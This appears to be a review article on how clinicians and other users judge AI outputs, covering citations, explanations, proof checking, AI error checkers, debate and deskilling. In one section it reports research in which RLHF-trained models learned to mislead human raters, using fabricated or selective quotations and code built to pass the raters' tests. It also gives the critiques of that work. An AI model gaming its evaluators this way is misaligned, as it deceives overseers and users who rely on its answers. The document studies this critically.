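Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right. The researchers asked them to rate the passages regardless of whether they agreed with the answer, and repeated this instruction above every rating. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a respected source would not influence the ratings.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Overall, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so they seemed about equally good at taking right advice and resisting wrong advice. The balance disappeared when Chanda and colleagues separated the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

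| | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer (RAIR) | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Once physicians had decided that a citation supported CORA, they gave up their own answer about 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Their knowledge of dermatology gave them little further protection after that decision, so they had to tell right advice from wrong mainly when rating the citation.

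To see how well the ratings did this work, we can use the 192 questions that three physicians each rated. Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three found a supporting citation. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Majority view of the citations | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 143 | 11 | 92.9% |
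| None supports the answer | 25 | 13 | 65.8% |

If a lack of support counts as a flag, the physicians flagged 54% of CORA's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. This check is useful, but it missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers. About two-thirds of the flagged answers were right, because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong.

This helps to explain why the physicians lost more right answers through underreliance on CORA than through overreliance. In the 219 disagreements in which one side was right, they failed to take up 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 of their own. In 33 of the 61 cases, they saw no support in the citations. If they had followed CORA in all 219 disagreements, they would have ended with 171 right answers instead of 141.

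Chanda and colleagues classify the overall result as "appropriate reliance" because both rates were above 50%. But the physicians did not meet Schemmer and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires them to outperform the AI alone. CORA answered about 88% of the 192 questions correctly, and the physicians' final overall accuracy was 82.6%.

The 17 spoiled answers may still matter more than one would expect from their number, because when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis over a misleading citation, the tool has harmed the patient.

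### What the ratings can and cannot explain

The 34.8% figure comes from only 23 decisions, and it would have been 47.8% if three more physicians had kept their answers. The difference between 34.8% and 92.0% is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals (17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%) don't overlap. But the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 percentage points.

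A more serious problem with reading the figures as an effect of citations is that the physicians themselves decided which answers seemed supported, after they had seen CORA's answer. The researchers did not assign this at random.

Physicians' ratings of a citation can correlate with whether they change their answers even if the citation didn't influence their decisions. Suppose a physician hesitates between rosacea and lupus for a patient with a red face and picks lupus. CORA answers rosacea and cites a passage about facial redness. Because she was already half inclined towards rosacea, she may both rate the passage as supportive and change her answer. A colleague who is sure of lupus may rate the same passage as inadequate and keep her answer. The instruction to rate the passages separately may have reduced this problem, but the physicians agreed only weakly to moderately about individual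 citations, so the ratings depended heavily on the reader.

Every physician saw citations, so the study also can't show whether they did better or worse than they would have with CORA's answer alone. The 92% and 34.8% resistance rates come from two different sets of decisions, so they don't measure a decline, although the abstract says resistance "fell" from one to the other. Some of the overall improvement may have come from physicians thinking about each question twice.

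Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle most of this question. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its subject, passages that contradict it, or no passages at all. This would show whether apparent support makes physicians change their answers, and whether a passage on the right subject is enough to do so.

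Suppose an AI system recommends trimethoprim for a urinary tract infection in a patient taking methotrexate, which is a dangerous combination. The system might cite a genuine, current guideline that recommends trimethoprim for these infections but doesn't cover patients on methotrexate. A doctor who checks only whether the guideline matches the answer will become more confident in a dangerous prescription.

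The study differed from ordinary practice in two ways. It used only the 45% of questions for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, so citations in a clinic would probably be weaker. The physicians also had to rate every passage before they could answer. Busy doctors may never open the source, and they would then be relying on the presence of a citation rather than on what it says.

### Reasoning, lists and bare answers

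An explanation by a language model can also serve as evidence if it points to signs that a doctor can check in the image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared different formats with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

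- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place and recorded how often each radiologist's diagnosis matched the AI's first choice:

| What radiologists saw | Diagnosis and explanation both right: followed | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong: followed | Both wrong: followed | Accuracy compared with no AI |
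|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

Only the group with step-by-step reasoning clearly outperformed the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the list supports this conclusion, since radiologists who saw a list followed most of the wrong diagnoses. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones about 30% of the time, as did those who also saw the reasoning, so that comparison doesn't support it.

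Faulty explanations did not discourage the professionals from following correct diagnoses either. They followed them slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had been using the explanations to test the diagnoses, the errors should have made them hesitate. They may have judged the diagnoses mainly against the scans, which would have helped them in these cases.

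The reasoning format did better partly because its advice was more accurate. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list and only the first item was scored. The reasoning group was still ahead after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning.

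The 80% for the list needs similar caution. GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in different formats, and it made the most with the list. Radiologists might have got some of the additional cases wrong in the same way by themselves. But the list format itself could also mislead them. Spitzer and colleagues point to older research in which people who saw a list of possible causes became less likely to think of causes missing from it. Radiologists who see five diagnoses may likewise assume the list is complete, even when the correct diagnosis isn't on it.

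Persuasive text has a stronger effect on people with less knowledge. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives figures from the skin disease study in which wrong advice misled lay people more than primary care clinicians. When the AI was right, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations and 14.6% with the answer alone.

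Adding explanations to the AI's answers did not make the clinicians meaningfully more accurate, but it brought their confidence closer to how often they were right. That could still be useful in practice, because a doctor who knows her diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or ask a specialist before acting on it.

### When a model contradicts a clinical trial

So far, the evidence has come with the AI's answer, but doctors may also have good evidence of their own that contradicts it. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, created such conflicts for 32 physicians, nearly all still in training. The physicians chose between two treatments labelled only "red" and "blue" for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

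For every patient, they first saw results from an invented randomised trial in which the red treatment improved survival and caused no more side effects than the blue one. After choosing a treatment, they saw a model's predictions for that patient and chose again. After this second choice, they learned how the model had performed in validation and whether its training data included similar patients.

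The physicians responded strongly to the model's predictions, even though they knew nothing yet about how well it worked. In one case where both the trial and the training data represented the patient well, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) switched to blue. In another, the model also predicted worse side effects from red, and 28 (88%) switched.

Switching was not necessarily a mistake. Both patients had a high-risk form of the disease, and a good model might predict the outcome for such patients better than a trial's average result would. The data were also invented, so neither treatment was the right answer, and the study can't yield an RSR. It does show that physicians gave a great deal of weight to predictions before they had any reason to think the model was good.

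The information about the model came too late to change many decisions. For one patient not represented in the trial or the training data, 23 physicians switched to blue when they saw the model's predictions. When they then learned that the model had not trained on similar patients, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice. The warning had more effect in another case, where nine physicians changed their choice.

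One physician trusted the model more because of it: "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it." Another treated it as a disclaimer that mattered little because the model had performed well in validation. But good validation results are weak evidence that the model will be right about a patient unlike any it was validated on.

For three of the patients, the physicians also learned whether the model had passed a further test. Researchers had supposedly applied the model to records of patients like those in the trial, to see whether it reproduced the trial's result. Physicians became more confident when the model had passed and less confident when it had failed, although the change was clear for only one patient. These responses were sensible, but when Hussain and colleagues asked what the test involved, 20 of the 32 physicians were unsure or answered wrongly.

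A doctor in that position can react correctly to the words "passed" and "failed", but she can't judge whether the test is relevant to her patient. A model might reproduce a trial's result for typical patients and still be wrong about a patient with kidney disease, if the trial excluded such patients.

The display may have favoured the model. It labelled the trial "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which might have made the predictions seem more relevant. The physicians also had to choose one of the two treatments, so they couldn't consult a myeloma specialist about the conflict, as they might in practice.

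### Paths through a knowledge graph

There may be no guideline or trial to cite for a new use of an existing drug. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a model that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. As evidence, TxGNN displays a chain of facts from a knowledge graph that connects the drug to the disease.

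One prediction is that amyl nitrite, a drug that widens blood vessels, might help people with a rare inherited disorder that makes the body retain too much water. The path runs as follows:

disorder → the gene AVPR2 → congestive heart failure → the gene NPR1 → amyl nitrite

Mutations in AVPR2 cause the disorder, and amyl nitrite acts on NPR1, which helps the body get rid of water. Heart failure, which also makes the body retain fluid, is linked to both genes. An expert can check each of these links separately and then ask whether together they give a reason to try the drug.

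Twelve experts, most of them doctors, tested the tool by each judging 16 predictions, 12 right and 4 wrong. They saw some predictions with paths and others with only TxGNN's confidence score. With paths, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they took longer over each prediction. Eleven of the 12 found the predictions and explanations valuable.

The extra time suggests that the experts examined the paths. But three-quarters of the predictions were right, so an expert could have improved just by accepting more of them. In this invented example, paths raise accuracy by half in two different ways:

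| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without paths | 6 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| With paths, expert accepts more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 12 of 16 |
| With paths, expert distinguishes better | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 12 of 16 |

Huang and colleagues report one accuracy figure for right and wrong predictions combined, so it doesn't show whether seeing paths helped experts reject wrong predictions as well as accept right ones. They also report that experts were more confident in right predictions when they saw paths. Better calibration would also require confidence in wrong predictions to rise less, or fall. Even separate figures for right and wrong predictions would have been rough, because only four predictions were wrong.

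There is reason to worry about the second row. The graph has 123,527 entries and about 8 million links, so the average entry has at least 65 links. A chain of a few facts can probably connect many drugs to many diseases, including drugs that would not help, and every fact in such a chain may be true.

Huang and colleagues showed that TxGNN depends on the links it marks as important. Keeping only those links, about 15% of the total, lowered its score from 0.890 to 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing them lowered it to 0.628. The paths therefore seem to show accurately what the predictions are based on. An expert still needs to know the biology to judge whether that basis is good enough to conclude that a drug will work.

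### Telling support from persuasion

Evidence helps a user distinguish right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different for the two. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If a user sees evidence that seems to support an answer, the odds that the answer is right should change as follows:

Odds after = odds before × (share of right answers that seem supported ÷ share of wrong answers that seem supported)

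On the 192 questions in Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA gave 168 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. The physicians found support for 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. They were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to find support for a right answer as for a wrong one, so finding support should have raised the odds moderately, to about 13 to 1. If they had found support for only 5% of the wrong answers, the odds would have risen to about 119 to 1.

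A citation picked at random is as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, so it doesn't help the user judge the answer and should not make them more confident. But Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had selected the citations at random.

How a system finds its evidence affects the ratio. CORA's language model cites the passages it used to reach its answer. If it misreads a passage, it will still cite it, and the passage is likely to share the answer's subject and much of its wording. A separate search is more likely to find evidence that conflicts with a wrong answer, especially if it looks for conflicting as well as supporting evidence. TripleCheck, the biomedical checker from Novo Nordisk, flags contradictions in this way, and Yang's prototype was meant to show when research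 did not support a suggestion. No trial described here has compared such a design with ordinary citations to see which leads professionals to reject more wrong answers.

The evidence also has to address the point on which the answer might be wrong. Hou and colleagues' system extracts the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome from the summary of each clinical trial. Doctors learn to frame questions in these terms, so the display can help them see quickly whether a trial applies. A doctor considering trimethoprim might see that a trial enrolled otherwise healthy adults with urinary tract infections, whereas her patient has arthritis and takes methotrexate.

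Many differences between a patient and the participants in a trial are harmless, and doctors constantly treat people who wouldn't have qualified for any trial. The display can show the doctor that this patient differs from those in the trial, but she still needs to know that the difference in methotrexate use matters.

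## What can users do when an output goes beyond what they know?

People often turn to AI because they don't know enough themselves. A doctor who prescribes trimethoprim every week may ask a system about a rare disease she last read about in medical school. She is then no more likely to suspect a wrong answer than a right one, so her own knowledge doesn't help her judge it. Asking a specialist may not be enough either, because in some fields AI is now more accurate than the specialists.

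### When the expert is the one who is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring specialty much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access but no hints, got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

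The model's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong when they didn't match the specialists' solutions. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own work. After they corrected these, the model's answer was right in every one of those cases.

How much a disagreement should count against an AI system depends on how good the system is. Suppose that a specialist gets 90% of such problems right and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. The 90% is invented, but the models' scores below come from the study. Out of 1,000 problems:

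| | Specialist wrong, model right | Specialist right, model wrong | Chance that the model is the one that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (98% right) | 98 | 18 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (54% right) | 54 | 414 | 12% |

The same specialist has good reason to reject DeepSeek's answer when it differs from hers, but she should recheck her own calculation when Astra's answer differs.

Her knowledge is still useful in both cases. Some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to a specialist. For example, two models tackled a problem about four-dimensional spacetime with published formulas that hold only in five dimensions. With Astra, the specialists knew enough to recognise their own mistakes once they had a reason to look for them. They had less reason to recheck problems where its answer matched theirs, so any shared mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

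### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes be sure of a result without understanding its proof. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasively it is written.

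This is the strongest form of knowledge-based inspection, because it compares every step of the output with an explicit and exact set of rules. One example is the "dying percolation conjecture", which Chandra and colleagues list among the open problems that AI agents have solved. Imagine an endless grid of pipes in which each pipe is open with probability *p* and blocked otherwise, independently of the others. Let θ(*p*) be the probability that water poured in at one junction can spread without limit. Below a certain threshold, *p*<sub>c</sub>, this probability is zero, and above it the probability is positive. The theorem says what happens exactly at the threshold, on a grid with any number of dimensions from two upwards:

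θ(*p*<sub>c</sub>) = 0

The proof has a Lean version, so a reader doesn't have to check the argument, only that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture. If the statement used "below the threshold" instead of "at the threshold", Lean would accept a very short proof, because θ is zero below the threshold by definition. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't settle the conjecture. VERDICT, the system that matches patients to clinical trials, has the same weakness when its language model misreads a criterion. A careful reader will also confirm that the Lean proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

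Checking the statement takes some knowledge, though much less than checking the proof. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal training in mathematics have prompted AI agents to solve some open problems. These people can use Lean to check the proof, but may need a mathematician to confirm that the statement matches the problem.

Few subjects allow this kind of check, because it needs exact definitions and rules from which the answer follows. A hospital can write down the rule that nobody on methotrexate should take trimethoprim, and a program can apply it without error. But the rule comes from observations of patients and can't be derived from axioms. Chandra and colleagues point out that even in theoretical physics, a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late in the research, after someone has constructed a theory, chosen a question about it and turned that question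 into a calculation.

### AI systems that look for errors

Where nobody can prove an answer, a second AI system can at least show a person where to look. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a study by Peter May and colleagues, who planted errors in simulated discharge summaries for cancer patients. The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and laboratory values that didn't match. These are the shares that each reviewer found:

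| Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| GPT o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists (average) | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% |

Cancer specialists know a good deal about chemotherapy, so they probably missed many of the errors because the documents were long and complex, not because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. Using AI to find such errors is promising because the specialist can compare a dose the model marks as suspicious with the patient's record and decide for herself. But the choice of model matters a great deal. Gemma, which a hospital can run on its own computers, found fewer errors than the specialists did.

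The results compare models with specialists, so they don't show how well a specialist would do with a model's help. A detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which May and colleagues mention as a concern. False alarms matter more in ordinary documents, which are likely to contain fewer errors than documents written for a test. When errors are rare, a checker may be wrong about half of the claims it flags, as the checker for cardiology guidelines was. A busy doctor may then stop reading its flags.

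### Letting two AI systems argue

When an AI checker marks a sentence as doubtful, the flag is less useful to a reader who can't check it. A lay person reading about an unfamiliar technology, for example, may have to choose which system to believe. One proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Its proponents hope each system will point out flaws in the other's case that the person would have missed.

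Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this in experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as "mirror life". For each question, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI consultant instructed to argue for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

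Some of those who read a debate later discussed it with other people or with two language models. The table shows their accuracy before that discussion:

| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, in the group that later talked to other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, in the group that later talked to language models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Single AI consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

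Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judgement and that a single consultant doesn't. The first row makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. It is the only row with a statistically clear improvement, and that group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may just be a return towards 50%. The group's final score was also not clearly better than guessing. But accuracy rose in all three groups that read a debate, from about 48% to 59% when combined, so debate probably does help, although people were still wrong about four times in ten.

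The result for the consultant fits Jones and colleagues' finding that, when people get no feedback, a language model can persuade them of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. A debate at least gives a layperson the other side of the argument.

People's confidence after a debate also helped predict whether they were right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74% were right, compared with about 61% of everyone in the groups that Carro and colleagues analysed for this. Someone who is still unsure after reading both sides therefore has good reason to look for other evidence. Talking it over with other people did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

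Having another AI system judge the debate produced mixed results when Carro and colleagues tried it with several models weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but it lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These methods may also become less effective as the systems they check improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise. It also cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight, including debate, in which all four succeeded less often as the system being checked grew stronger.

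### Answers trained to win approval

Users can ask another AI system to check an output, but they then have to decide whether to trust the checker. The two systems may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same texts. Training can also teach a model to sound right even when it is wrong. Developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained further to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, RLHF may reward answers that merely convince them.

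*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, with the text in front of them. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests.

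The researchers used two versions of the reading task, with different models predicting the ratings. They compared how often people accepted wrong answers from before and after the training:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments about such texts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
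| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the share of right answers hardly changed. They also didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

In the reading task, the model learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. In the programming task, because people usually wrote two or three simple tests, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model then produced wrong programs that passed every test people wrote, and its programs became harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. A formal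 proof can cover every case, including those nobody thinks to test.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training was unrealistic. The software cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the texts, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being correct. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

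Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version with general ratings. They used a newer model, gave both models the full texts and let the one answering the questions reason first. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer gained higher predicted ratings at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the shortened texts, the model learned little, but this problem did not return. This suggests the original result also depended on the older model or on other details of the training.

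*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports rerunning only one of the three versions, without repeating the tests with people. It accepts that rewarding approval can give models an incentive to mislead, and says it would be somewhat surprising if the shortened inputs explained most of the programming result. In a reply published in the same paper, the original researchers argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the texts from the rating model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

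The objection seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. The experiment is still relevant to users who face outputs beyond their knowledge, because it shows what can happen when a model learns to satisfy a judge who lacks the facts. Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers instead of answers that people would approve, and people accepted those models' wrong answers far less often. Someone choosing an AI checker should therefore ask how many known errors it has caught, since users' satisfaction is a poor guide.

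### Does using AI wear away the knowledge that checking needs?

Even a user who can check a system's outputs today may lose that ability if the system does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021, doctors used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than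 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

There are several reasons for caution:

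- Nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The known difference in sex doesn't explain the fall, since there were more men afterwards and men are likelier to have adenomas.
- The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.
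- Other results did not clearly get worse. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, and doctors found cancer in 0.8% of examinations before and 1.2% after.

Sánchez classifies the finding as a "signal", a label for evidence from a single study or from a study design that doesn't rule out other explanations.

A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

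| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The 36.3% may partly reflect differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and fewer of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. After adjustment for such differences, the doctors did about as well as they had at the start, so working with AI had neither harmed their skills nor clearly improved them.

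The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the research on this question as inconsistent. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial also can't rule out a moderate loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

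Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors maintained their detection rates when working without AI after it was introduced. But the study lasted three years, and doctors may improve over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

All of these studies measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, and none tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Spotting a growth also depends heavily on attention. In an experiment cited by Zhou and by Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. A doctor who has stopped searching the whole image may still know what an adenoma looks like, and she may recover the habit faster than she could relearn forgotten facts.

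Hospitals can watch for a decline by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find. Zhou's unit at Stanford, which doesn't use such a tool, already reports each doctor's detection rate and helps those with low rates improve.

Knowledge could also be lost more slowly, if new specialists never acquire it. Chandra and colleagues observe that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young physicists, who would have learned the methods while producing an original result. Now that an AI agent can produce the result for a few dollars, they think supervisors should assign such problems only as exercises. Students may find it harder to spend days on a calculation that adds nothing new, but the specialists who found the errors in their own solutions were able to because they had learned to do such calculations themselves.
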